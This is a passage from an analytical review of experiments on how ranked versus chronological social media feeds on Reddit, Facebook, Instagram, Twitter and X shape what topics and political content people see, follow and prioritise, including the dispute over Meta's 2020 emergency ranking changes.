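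The experiment also allows a rough comparison between rank and taste. Participants had listed their interests beforehand. Their odds of picking a post were 40% higher if it matched a listed topic, and 110% higher if it came from a subreddit (one of Reddit's topic communities) they visited often. Moving a post from first place to the lower half cut the odds by 40%, so moving it from the lower half to first place raised them by about two-thirds. That is a somewhat larger effect than a match with a listed topic, and a smaller one than a match with a favourite subreddit. The researchers could not assign interests at random, so the figures for taste are less reliable than those for rank.

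The study's counts allow an estimate of what would happen if a ranking favoured one topic throughout, though the study did not test this. Suppose a feed has five posts about politics and five about sport, all equally appealing. Politics would receive 57% of selections if it filled the top five places and 43% if it filled the bottom five. Its share of attention would therefore change by 14 percentage points, while its share of exposure would stay at half of the posts on the screen.

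Chan and colleagues did not find several effects they expected. Rank did not significantly affect how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was. Showing the numbers of upvotes and comments also did not significantly affect choices or ratings, or widen the gap between high and low ranks. But the result for choices is imprecise. Showing the numbers raised the odds of selection by an estimated 14%, with a 95% interval from a 23% fall to a 63% rise. Each extra thousand upvotes raised the odds by an estimated 0.3%, with an upper limit of 1.2%. At that limit, a lead of 30,000 upvotes would raise the odds by more than 40%.

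A newer experiment did find a strong effect of displayed popularity. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 204 Americans to choose one of ten news articles on each of four subjects. They separately randomised the articles' positions and their displayed likes and shares. Articles at the top received 17.8% of clicks and those at the bottom 7.8%. Articles with the most likes received 21% and those with the fewest 7.2%.

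Position mattered in both experiments, and their different results on displayed popularity are compatible. The Reddit posts came from 36 communities, so people could choose by subject, and most already had tens of thousands of upvotes, so the numbers did little to distinguish them. D'Ignazi and colleagues used articles from different outlets about the same event and exaggerated the differences in likes, from a handful to thousands. Their readers had little else to go on and relied on the numbers. Displayed popularity is therefore more likely to explain which account of an event people read than which topic they turn to.

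### From position to later ranking

Position affects what people notice, which affects what they engage with, and engagement in turn affects later positions. Hogg and Lerman describe the first two steps with a simple formula:

probability of a vote = visibility of the position × appeal of the story

A story's visibility is the chance that someone looks at whatever is in its position, and its appeal is the chance that someone who has looked at the story votes for it. Ranking changes visibility but not appeal, which depends on the story and the audience.

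Suppose 10% of the people who look at story A vote for it, and 20% of those who look at story B vote for it. Everyone looks at the top of the list, and a fifth of people look at the middle. If A starts at the top and B in the middle, 100 visitors will give A about ten votes and B about four. If the positions are swapped, B will get about twenty votes and A about two. A platform that then sorts by votes will keep whichever story started at the top in that position, even though the audience likes B twice as much.

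Evidence from Music Lab supports the distinction between noticing something and liking it. Krumme and colleagues found that popularity and screen position influenced which songs people sampled, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. The Reddit ratings fit this pattern, since rank changed what people picked but not what they thought of it. Vote counts may work differently from position. In Hogg and Lerman's experiment, people who opened a story voted for it 66% of the time when counts were visible and 50% when they were not, and the researchers concluded that counts can change preferences as well as direct attention.

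In Lerman and Hogg's experiment, the list sorted by total votes had almost stopped changing after about 50 people. Stories at the top were collecting votes faster than the others, so a better story lower down had little chance of overtaking them. Sorting by the latest vote prevented this, because any story that received a vote moved to the top. But visitors then saw fewer of the most appealing stories near the top than they did when the list was sorted by total votes.

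The loop can also spread one group's tastes to another. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2025), participants clicked on news articles and could also highlight them, and these actions determined how the articles were ranked for later participants. One version counted only clicks and gave everybody the same list. The other gave highlights a large bonus and built separate lists for readers on the left, centre and right. People with extreme views highlighted more, so the articles they chose ranked higher in the second version, and more moderate readers on the same side then saw and clicked on those articles more often. The experiment measured political stance rather than topic, and it changed two features of the ranking at once. But the mechanism could also apply to topics if the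 most active users have unusual interests.

### From small lists to real feeds

These experiments used small, fixed sets of items: 48 songs, a list of science stories, or ten posts. X ranks well over a thousand candidate posts per request, and the user will never reach most of them. The difference between first and tenth place in a short list may therefore understate how much ranking can affect attention. Chan and colleagues also suggest that comparing first place with fiftieth might show stronger effects.

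New posts, by contrast, limit how much an early lead can grow. Songs stayed in Music Lab for weeks, long enough for such a lead to build. When Krumme and colleagues simulated the sorted market for 100,000 listens instead of 2,500, inequality rose further and unpredictability fell only slightly. A feed that drops posts after two days gives a lucky post much less time to benefit. Luck should also matter less for topics than for single items. If a thousand posts about football compete with a thousand about politics, both topics will have lucky hits, which will largely cancel out. A ranking has to favour a topic consistently to change its share by much, as in the politics and sport example.

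The sessions in these experiments were short. The median Music Lab visitor listened to one song, and the median participant in the Reddit experiment spent 55 seconds on each feed and had to choose something. People using a real app can scroll past everything, search for a subject or close the app. The experiments are therefore better at measuring how people divide their attention among the options they are shown than how much attention a topic would receive in ordinary use.

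Participants also had no accounts to follow. On a real platform, someone who sees too little football in the feed can go straight to a club's page, and loyalty to a familiar account may outweigh its position. Position seems to matter even in feeds people have chosen. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports that likes fell sharply at lower ranks in a feed of academic posts on the social network Bluesky, although the feed showed the newest posts first. That evidence is observational, and lower posts were also older. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarises a randomised test on a live discussion site, but it tested displayed popularity rather than position. Muchnik and colleagues randomly divided more than 100,000 new comments into groups and found that comments starting with one artificial up-vote were more likely to receive further up-votes.

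Ranking can therefore change what people attend to even when the makeup of the audience stays the same, but percentages from short lists of songs, stories and screenshots cannot be applied to Facebook or X. Estimating the effect there requires experiments that change the feeds people already use.

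## What changes when the same users leave a ranked feed?

Andrew Guess of Princeton University and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. It belonged to the same collaboration between Meta and outside academics as the 2020 segregation study, and *Science* published it in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*

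### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In August 2020, Meta placed survey invitations at the top of American adults' feeds. According to Iyer, researchers asked those who accepted to complete five surveys, share their activity on the platform, and let software track their internet use elsewhere. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). From 24 September to 23 December, the researchers gave a randomly chosen group a chronological feed and left everyone else on the ranked one.

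Switching to a chronological feed cut participants' time on the apps by about a fifth. The team's own statement, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), reports that participants with a ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average monthly user in the United States, while those with a chronological feed spent 37% more. The content of the feeds also changed. The statement gives relative changes, which the last column converts into percentage points, assuming that the average shares describe the ranked feed.

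| Content | Average share of feed | Change with a chronological feed | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, Facebook | 13.5% | up 15.2% | +2.1 |
| Political, Instagram | 5.3% | up 4.8% | +0.3 |
| From untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | up 68.8% | +1.8 |
| From untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | up 22.1% | +0.3 |
| Uncivil, Facebook | 3.2% | down 43% | −1.4 |

The 15% rise in political content on Facebook is a relative increase. Politics went from about 13.5% of the feed to about 15.6%, or roughly one extra political post in every fifty.

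Facebook's ranking therefore reduced the share of politics in the feed. It gave politics about 13% less of the feed than newest-first order did for similar people with similar friends. Guess was a little more cautious in an interview with the political scientist Matt Grossmann (Grossmann (2023), *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*), describing the default feed as "somewhat suppressing or at least not encouraging political content". The caution is reasonable, because the experiment can't show whether the ranking disfavoured politics as a subject or merely limited prolific accounts such as news outlets.

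Comparing the two feeds helps explain why political news made up more of what American adults saw on Facebook in 2020 than of what they shared. Guess told Grossmann that political news, like political content in general, took up more of the chronological feed than of the ranked one. The large followings of news Pages are therefore a likelier explanation than ranking, which reduced political news's share of the feed.

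In a companion experiment from the same project, researchers removed every reshared post from the feed, which changed the proportion of political content more than reordering the feed did. Political content fell by nearly 20% as a proportion of the feed, and political news fell by more than half, because most of the political news people saw on Facebook had been reshared.

The chronological feed may have shown participants less political content in total, even though politics made up a larger share of what they saw. They spent a fifth less time on Facebook, and the political share was 15% larger. If they scrolled at the same speed as before, they saw about 9% less political content over the three months, as a rough estimate.

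In the surveys, the team detected no significant effect on how far apart participants stood on policy, how much they disliked the other party, or what they knew about politics. Iyer says political participation, including voting, did not change either. These results don't show whether a feed with more politics made politics seem more important. Three months may also be too short to see an effect, and participants still had television, friends and the rest of the internet. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports that an experiment during the same election cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in the feed by about 70%, again without a measurable effect on attitudes.

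Who took part limits what the figures on topics can show. In the reshares experiment, 193,880 of the 14.6 million people who saw the invitation consented, or 1.3%, according to Iyer. The researchers weighted their results to resemble the wider population in predicted politics, number of friends, number of political Pages followed and days active, but weighting can't correct for traits they did not measure.

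The other problem is that participants' friends mostly stayed on ranked feeds. They kept reacting to what the ranking showed them, and some of their posts and reshares then appeared in the chronological feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* raises a broader version of this problem. If ranking rewards a certain kind of post, people may write more of it, and more of it is then available to show everyone, including people with chronological feeds. Guess and colleagues measured how ranking selects from existing posts but could not measure how it affects which posts people write.

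### The emergency measures

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, a group led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the experiment's ranked feed was not Facebook's usual one. They pointed out that Meta had introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking while the experiment was running, which Guess and colleagues had not reported. The changes were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election, as false claims of voter fraud spread.

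Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset that counts views of links to news sites. Between election day, 3 November 2020, and 8 March 2021, the fraction of these views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. Election day came 40 days into a 90-day experiment, so the measures could have affected more than half of it.

A rough calculation shows how much this might matter. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed was 40.9% lower than that of the chronological feed. Suppose the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, affected only the ranked feed, and applied throughout the experiment. Without them, the ranked feed's untrustworthy share would have been about 22% lower than the chronological feed's, instead of 41%. This estimate favours the critics in one respect, because the measures did not cover the first 40 days. But Bagchi and colleagues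 note that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the measures' effect, in which case the drop they caused was larger than 24%. The two groups also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted any post from a source with two or more reports against it.

Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, objected in Courthouse News that the paper makes Facebook's standard algorithm look good at stopping misinformation. The paper had included the caveat that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is a fair defence of the experiment as a measurement of Facebook's feed in the autumn of 2020, but a weaker defence of the general conclusions about Facebook's algorithm that many readers drew from it.

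The dispute is about untrustworthy news, and nobody in it measured whether the emergency measures changed the share of politics. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of political content by about 2.1 percentage points and the share of content from untrustworthy sources by about 1.8 points. If most of the extra untrustworthy posts were political, they would account for most of the rise in politics, and anything that distorted one figure could distort the other. The direction of that distortion would depend on what replaced the posts Meta pushed down. If family photos replaced them, the measures made the ranking appear to reduce politics more than it usually did. If posts from reliable news outlets replaced them, the share of politics would have changed little, or even risen.

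Bagchi and colleagues also point out that platforms don't register changes to their ranking in advance, as researchers do with their plans, which affects every study of this kind. The timing of most of the 63 changes is still not public. The ranked feed can change from week to week during an experiment, while the chronological feed follows one simple rule throughout.

### Twitter's control group

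In a longer experiment, Twitter had kept a randomly chosen 1% of accounts on a chronological feed since 2016, adding new accounts at random as people joined. Huszár and colleagues, most of them Twitter employees, compared this control group with a treatment group of 4% of accounts, which had the ranked feed.

Their measure of amplification is based on reach. A tweet counts as seen if at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. The reach of a set of tweets is the proportion of users who saw at least one of them in a given period, such as a day, and

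amplification = (reach in the ranked group ÷ reach in the chronological group) − 1

If a party's tweets reach 10% of users with a ranked feed and 5% of those with a chronological one, their amplification is 100%. Zero means both groups were equally likely to see them.

Huszár and colleagues applied the measure to 3,634 accounts of legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany between April and August 2020. In every country except Germany, ranking amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party significantly more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, amplification was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Removing senior members of the government from the data left the pattern much the same. Ranking generally amplified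 far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

The pattern disappeared when the researchers looked at legislators individually. Ranking increased some legislators' reach by as much as 400% and reduced others', but an individual's amplification had no statistically significant association with party.

Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose there are two parties with two politicians each. On the chronological feed, every politician reaches a different 10% of users, so each party reaches 20%. Ranking then doubles every politician's reach to 20%, which is an individual amplification of 100%. In the first party, ranking shows each politician to their colleague's existing audience, so the party still reaches only 20% of users. In the second, each politician gains a different set of viewers who are new to the party, so the party reaches 40%. Group amplification is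 therefore 0% for the first party and 100% for the second, even though all four politicians gained equally. The individual figures are relevant to whether Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing politicians, and the group figures to which party's messages reached more of the public.

We can't tell from either set of figures whether ranking gave politics more of the feed. Every party in the study had positive amplification, but that is a measure of reach, which counts a user once whether that person saw one political tweet or fifty. A ranking that replaced ten tweets in a single devoted follower's feed with one tweet in each of five strangers' feeds would raise a politician's reach but halve the number of times anyone saw the politician. Reach also doesn't account for the other posts in the feed, so football and cookery might have gained even more. When Huszár and colleagues extended the analysis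 to news articles, they excluded recipes and sport, which a comparison between topics would need. Their result is about slant and who benefits when politicians compete for an audience.

The researchers say their estimates are probably too low. People in the control group saw retweets from people they followed who had ranked feeds, which made the two groups' timelines more alike. The control group also still received algorithmic suggestions of accounts to follow, along with trends and search results. Twitter also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment's results kept changing the ranked feed.

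### Elections, health and links in the timeline

Outsiders could not assign Twitter's users to feeds, but they could open their own accounts, known as sock puppets, and record both timelines. This allows a very close comparison because both feeds come from the same account, with the same list of followed users.

Bandy and Diakopoulos (2021), in *More Accounts, Fewer Links*, used this method to measure topics more finely than "politics". They divided a large network of Twitter users into eight communities and, for each one, created a puppet that followed the same accounts as a real member. For a month in early 2020, they collected each puppet's ranked and chronological timelines twice a day and sorted the tweets into clusters by subject. Ranking slightly increased exposure to a cluster about politics, but reduced exposure to clusters about deaths from COVID-19 and about health information.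 A general count of "news" or "public affairs" might have shown little change, since the gains for politics would have offset some of the losses for health.

Ranking also filled timelines from a wider range of accounts. The ten most frequent accounts supplied 45% of tweets in the average chronological timeline and 21% in the ranked one. A chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because it favours accounts that tweet often. If the accounts tweeting most about COVID-19 deaths also tweeted often in general, part of the fall in that topic could come from Twitter limiting repeated tweets from the same account rather than from how it treated the subject.

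Eight puppet accounts are a small sample. Towards Data Science's *How we Audited Twitter's Timeline Curation Algorithm* includes a reply to this objection from the audit's author, who says that all eight received fewer links, more suggested tweets and more varied sources, and that none showed the opposite. The reply doesn't cover topics, for which the results were mixed.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, used a larger set of puppet accounts to study the 2022 US midterm elections. Each of the 20 accounts started by following one candidate in a close Senate race. Twice a day it then followed six more users, drawn either from accounts its existing contacts had retweeted or from Twitter's suggestions. Twitter restricted two of the accounts, and the remaining 18 ended up with networks that leaned left, leaned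 right or were mixed.

Ranking reduced the share of election content only for the left-leaning accounts, but it showed all the accounts more tweets from candidates. A measure based on politicians' reach can't detect that drop in election content, which is a good reason not to read the Twitter staff's figures as evidence about topics.

The political slant of a timeline depended mostly on whom the account followed, though ranking shifted it slightly to the right in every group. The researchers never had the puppet accounts like, reply or retweet, because they wanted to see what ranking does before it has any feedback from the user. Twitter therefore had only the accounts' networks to work from. With a real person, the algorithm could also have learned from clicks, and its effect might have been larger or closer to that person's interests.

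Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, changed the feeds of real users without the platform's help. In November and December 2023, they recruited American users of X (formerly Twitter) through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. A browser extension recorded the tweets that loaded on participants' screens and, for the first week, changed nothing. In the second week it limited each of the 243 participants to one of X's two feeds, chosen at random, and in the third week it limited them to the other.

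In the chronological week, 3.26% of the tweets people saw contained a link to a news site, compared with 0.94% in the ranked week. Participants saw about 700 more tweets in the ranked week but fewer news links in total. The news links they saw in the ranked week came from outlets that were less extreme and less in line with their own politics. They liked, replied to and retweeted posts more often in the ranked week, but their engagement with news posts did not differ significantly between the two weeks.

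A ratio of more than three to one is far larger than anything Guess and colleagues found on Facebook, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted links to rated news sites, so their count included a newspaper's football report but not an argument about abortion without a link. X's published code filters out or marks down posts with external links, which would reduce the count whatever the links were about. A drop in links does not necessarily mean a drop in political content. For the 2020 puppets, ranking cut the proportion of tweets with external links from 51% to under 20%, while the politics cluster grew slightly. *Curating Quality?*, which also used puppets modelled on real users, found that the mix of major brands, local papers and other sources among the remaining links stayed fairly stable.

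The extension also recorded that only a third of the tweets people saw in the first week came from either feed. The rest came from profiles, searches, replies and other parts of the site. Wang and colleagues included tweets from all these sources in their experimental figures, because changing someone's feed may also change which profiles they visit. Even a complete change in the home feed's ranking therefore has no direct effect on much of what people see on X.

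### People who choose the chronological feed

Although X offers both feeds, comparing people who prefer one with people who prefer the other can't replace an experiment, because people choose a feed for reasons that also affect which topics they see. Many of those who choose a chronological feed may want breaking news, or follow a short list of accounts closely and dislike missing anything. They would see a different mix of topics than other users on either feed.

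Suppose that ranking increases politics for everybody, as follows:

| Group | Politics in a chronological feed | Politics in a ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political enthusiasts | 40% | 50% |
| Everyone else | 10% | 12% |

Suppose also that enthusiasts are 60% of the users who choose the chronological feed and 20% of those who stay with the ranked one. The average user then sees 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10, or 28% politics, on the chronological feed and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 12, or 19.6%, on the ranked feed. Ranking increases the share of politics that every user sees, but it appears to reduce it because enthusiasts make up more of the chronological feed's users.

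Comparing enthusiasts only with other enthusiasts would solve the problem here, but only because the table identifies them. A platform seldom knows how impatient its users are for news or how much they distrust algorithms. The accounts they follow are a better clue, but the feed influences those choices over time.

The difficulty remains even when researchers compare the same person on both feeds, as long as that person decides when to switch. In the first week of the experiment on X, 43% of participants saw tweets from both timelines. Someone may read the ranked feed on most days and turn to the chronological one during a match or on election night. The chronological sessions would then be full of sport and politics because of those events, and a researcher could easily attribute this to the feed. During that week, 7.5% of the tweets in the average chronological timeline had a news link,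 compared with 1.6% in the average ranked timeline. The difference between that gap and the one from the experimental weeks can't simply be attributed to self-selection, because the experimental figures include profiles and searches and the first-week figures don't.

How a platform offers a chronological feed affects who uses it. On Twitter in 2020, only people using the phone app could switch to seeing the latest tweets first, and the setting reverted to the ranked feed after a period of inactivity. Those who stayed on the chronological feed were therefore regular phone users who cared enough to change it back.

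Huszár and colleagues kept people who switched away from the ranked feed in the treatment group. The control group also contained people who would have switched, but there was no way to identify them, so dropping switchers from the treatment group alone would have made the two groups differ. Because the treatment group included people who no longer saw ranked tweets, the result understates the difference between a feed that is always ranked and one that never is.

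Wang and colleagues stopped participants from switching between feeds for two weeks, and average satisfaction with the site fell. On a five-point scale, it was 3.38 in the week when participants could switch freely, 3.23 with only the chronological feed and 3.21 with only the ranked one. The free week always came first, so participants may have grown tired of the study. But we would also expect the drop if people use each feed for a different purpose.

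Random assignment has a corresponding weakness for policy. The experiments by Guess and by Wang estimate the average effect of imposing a feed on people, most of whom would not have chosen it. The Digital Services Act gives users a choice of feed, and the people who use it may respond differently from the average participant. It therefore helps to study users according to the feed they started with, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did in an experiment on X in 2023. After leaving the ranked feed, a person who already follows forty news accounts could see far more politics, while someone who follows only friends and a bakery might see none.

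## Does a ranked feed change the audience it serves?

People often follow an account because it appeared in their ranked feed. If they later switch to a chronological feed, they still see that account's posts, so part of the ranking's influence remains. The experiments on Facebook and Instagram couldn't isolate this effect, because they only moved people off the ranked feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) moved some X users off the ranked feed and others onto it.

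### Switching the ranked feed on and off

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. When they joined the study in July 2023, 76% were using the ranked For You feed, which is X's default, and 24% were using the chronological Following feed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it until a second survey about seven weeks later. 4,965 people completed both surveys.

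This amounted to two experiments. Of the 1,206 participants who had started on the chronological feed, about half switched to the ranked feed and the rest stayed. Of the 3,759 who had started on the ranked feed, about half switched to the chronological one. The researchers compared switchers only with people who had started on the same feed, so people's original reasons for choosing a feed could not distort either comparison.

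Some participants (784 at the start and 599 at the end) also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, including the one they weren't using. Both feeds came from the same account at about the same time, which held the person, the follow list and the news constant. A language model then classified each post by political leaning and by the kind of account that published it.

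| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From official and other accounts | 9.3% | 9.8% |

X's ranking increased the share of posts about politics by almost four percentage points but cut the share from news outlets by more than half. Entertainment accounts gained most of the share that news outlets lost, and activists gained most of the rest. A researcher who counted only posts from news outlets would have wrongly concluded that the ranking suppressed politics.

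The kind of account is also a poor guide to the topic of its posts. In the ranked feed, accounts other than entertainment ones supplied 48.4% of posts, but 50.2% of posts were political, so some of the political posts must have come from entertainment accounts. News outlets may also have lost space simply because they lost the advantage that frequent posting gives them in a chronological feed.

### Why politics rose on X and fell on Facebook

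Compared with a chronological feed, ranking reduced the share of political posts by about 13% on Facebook in 2020 and increased it by about 8% on X in 2023. Both rankings gave less space to news, but on X an increase in other political posts more than made up for the loss.

The most likely reason is that the two companies optimised for different things. The median post in X's ranked feed had 933 likes, compared with 40 in the chronological feed. X selected posts that provoke a reaction. Stanford HAI reported that X's users react more readily to posts they disagree with, which gives political arguments an advantage. Meta also predicted engagement, but it applied other rules too. One of them pushed down sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, and Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* attributes the extra untrustworthy content in Facebook's chronological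 feed to the absence of that rule. If those sources mostly posted about politics, the rule would also have lowered the share of politics in the ranked feed.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, took a similar view of the slant of X's feed. He thinks the ranking promoted the most engaging political content, which happened to be conservative in the United States in 2023. The same objective could favour the left in another country.

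The two experiments differed in more than the objective. One took place during a presidential election, while Meta was applying emergency measures, and the other in a quieter summer. X's ranked feed also drew heavily on accounts that users didn't follow. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* provides cleaner evidence. It compares Twitter's ranking with one based on what users said they wanted to see. The alternative ranking showed users less angry, partisan and hostile content, although it may also have reinforced echo chambers. This result concerns the tone of posts, not the share of posts about politics, but it shows that a different objective can change the feed for the same users.

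Politics made up 46.5% of the chronological feed on X and about 15.6% on Facebook. That gap of about 31 points is much larger than the effect of ranking, which changed the share on each platform by two to four points. The size of the gap is uncertain because the studies classified posts differently. It still looks like strong support for the audience explanation, because people on X seem to follow far more accounts that post about politics. However, X's ranked feed may have influenced whom they followed, since three-quarters of the participants had been using it before the experiment began.

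### Which issues people thought important

In the second survey, participants ranked policy areas by priority. This is the study's closest measure of attention to topics, because it records which subjects people think matter. Gauthier and colleagues scored each person by how much they prioritised issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime.

Among people who started on the chronological feed, the average score was 37.8% for those who stayed on it and 42.5% for those who switched to the ranked feed, a difference of 4.7 points (95% interval 0.7 to 8.7). The quartiles of the scores are multiples of one third, which suggests that the score is the share of three issues that were Republican priorities. If so, the effect is equivalent to about one person in seven replacing an issue that wasn't a Republican priority with one that was.

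Switching the ranked feed off did not reverse this. Among people who had started on it, the average was 43.3% for those who kept it and 44.3% for those who switched it off, a difference that is not statistically significant. A small sample can't explain the lack of an effect, since this group was three times as large as the other. After seven weeks, people who were new to the ranked feed scored almost the same as people who had used it all along. This is what we would expect if the ranked feed changes people's priorities within weeks and the change then lasts.

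Opinions followed the same pattern. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to object to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, while leaving the ranked feed had no significant effect. Neither switch affected party allegiance or hostility towards the other party. These opinions show people's stances rather than which topics they attend to, and the issue rankings may partly reflect stance too. The researchers did not count posts about each policy area, so we can't tell whether the ranked feed showed people more posts about immigration or posts that treated it differently.

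### New follows

Gauthier and colleagues also examined which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end. People who had switched to the ranked feed were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological feed, and the whole increase in follows of political activists came from conservative ones. Follows of liberal accounts, news outlets and entertainment accounts did not change significantly. Entertainment had gained more space in the ranked feed than any other category, so more exposure doesn't always lead to more follows. Perhaps people are happy to watch a comedian whenever one appears, but follow commentators they agree with to be sure of seeing them.

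The new follows also affected the chronological feed. The extension saved both feeds, so the researchers could compare the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed with those of people who had not. X's ranking did not select the posts in these feeds, so the comparison isolates the effect of whom people followed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher, or 60% higher in relative terms, for people who had been on the ranked feed. With the follow list held fixed, ranking had increased the share of conservative posts by less than three points. The two figures measure slightly different things, and the first has a wide 95% interval (2.6 to 15.5 points). Still, they suggest that ranking may change what people see more by changing whom they follow than by selecting the day's posts.

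This would explain why switching the ranked feed on had effects that switching it off did not. For example, someone might follow 20 equally active accounts, two of which post about politics, so politics makes up 10% of their chronological feed. The ranked feed then shows them four more political accounts, which they follow. If they return to the chronological feed, politics will make up 6 of every 24 posts, or 25%. An experiment that began at this point might show the same share of politics in both feeds, which would suggest that ranking had no effect even though it had already more than doubled the share.

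The explanation is plausible, but Gauthier and colleagues did not test it directly. To do so, they would have had to turn the ranked feed on and then off again for the same group. They inferred that the effect persists, based on the contents of the chronological feeds and the fact that people who left the ranked feed kept following much the same accounts.

The two groups may also have responded differently because their members already differed. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a degree (63% against 56%), and more likely to use X for hard news (73% against 68%). When the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other, the results hardly changed. But they could not rule out unmeasured differences. For example, a desire for control might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly to the ranked one.

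The study also relied on most participants' own reports of whether they had used the assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time, and the extension showed 89% compliance among those who ran it. Imperfect compliance would normally make the effects look smaller than they were. The small samples behind the content figures are a bigger concern. If the 599 people who ran the extension at the end were divided like the full sample, only about 145 of them had started on the chronological feed. The 60% rise in posts from conservative accounts would then come from comparing two groups of about 70 people each.

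The experiment also covered only one platform, X, during one summer several months after Elon Musk bought it. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism researcher at the University of Navarra, told Science Media Centre Spain that seven weeks can't reveal the effects of years of exposure. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid, noted that the study provides no information about people new to X. Ranking may have the largest effect on whom these people follow, because they are building their lists from scratch.

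### Who stays, and what they post

Ranking also affects how much people use a platform. Among users who started on X's chronological feed, 82.1% of those who switched to the ranked feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 76.8% of those who stayed. On Facebook, leaving the ranked feed cut people's time on the app by about a fifth. The makeup of the user base depends on how much each group views, so ranking changes that makeup whenever it holds some groups' attention better than others'.

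Suppose political enthusiasts and other users each account for half of all viewing, and politics makes up 50% of what enthusiasts see and 10% of what the others see. A new ranking doesn't change either percentage of politics, but it makes enthusiasts spend 40% more time on the platform and everyone else 10% more. Enthusiasts now account for 56% of viewing, and the overall share of politics rises from 30% to 32.4%. Kitagawa's method would count the whole rise as a composition effect, although ranking caused it and nobody joined or left.

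A ranked feed could also change its audience. A study described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) found that X shows more rage-bait (posts that provoke anger) to people who say they are Democrats, for reasons that remain unclear. Those posts might keep Democrats scrolling for longer or drive them off the platform. Either would change the makeup of the audience, and the topics in the average feed could change as a result.

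People who write posts also respond to ranking. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that researchers have concentrated on whether ranked feeds change readers' beliefs and neglected their effect on the supply of posts. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the material available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". On this view, an experiment can find no effect on readers' beliefs over three months even if ranking is slowly changing what there is to read.

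Clementson's article is a commentary about misinformation and does not measure how much the supply has changed. There is some evidence that people learn what to post from the response they get. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From likes to trusts*, describe how users quickly discover that interesting, attention-grabbing posts attract likes even when they are inaccurate. They propose adding feedback that rewards accuracy, and report that it can reduce misinformation while maintaining engagement. The same learning could easily affect topics. Someone who posts about gardening and local elections, but gets responses only to the election posts, may well stop posting about gardening.

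If that happens on a large scale, the chronological feed no longer shows what a platform would be like without ranking. Suppose politics made up 10% of posts from followed accounts before a platform introduced ranking, and ranking raised it to 15% of the feed. Writers adapt, and a year later politics makes up 20% of posts from followed accounts and 27% of the ranked feed. An experiment at that point would compare 27% with 20% and measure an effect of seven points. But politics has gained 17 points since before ranking, and if nothing else has changed, ranking caused the whole increase.

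The large gap between the chronological feeds on X and Facebook therefore includes any effect that years of ranking have had on whom users follow, what they post and how long they stay. It also includes whatever differences in interests led people to choose one platform over the other. The experiments cannot show how much of the gap comes from each.

### Learning from behaviour that ranking has influenced

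Ranking models learn from what people click, but people can only click on what the feed shows them. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio built this loop into an economic model in *Ranking for engagement*. In their model, giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated how repeatedly training a recommender affects an audience whose tastes never change. Simulation helps because the researchers know every user's true tastes, which no platform does. Each simulated community had 100 users, and ten new items arrived at each step. Users chose one item at a time, based on how much they expected to like it and how high it ranked. An item in tenth place was given about a sixth of the weight it would have had in first.

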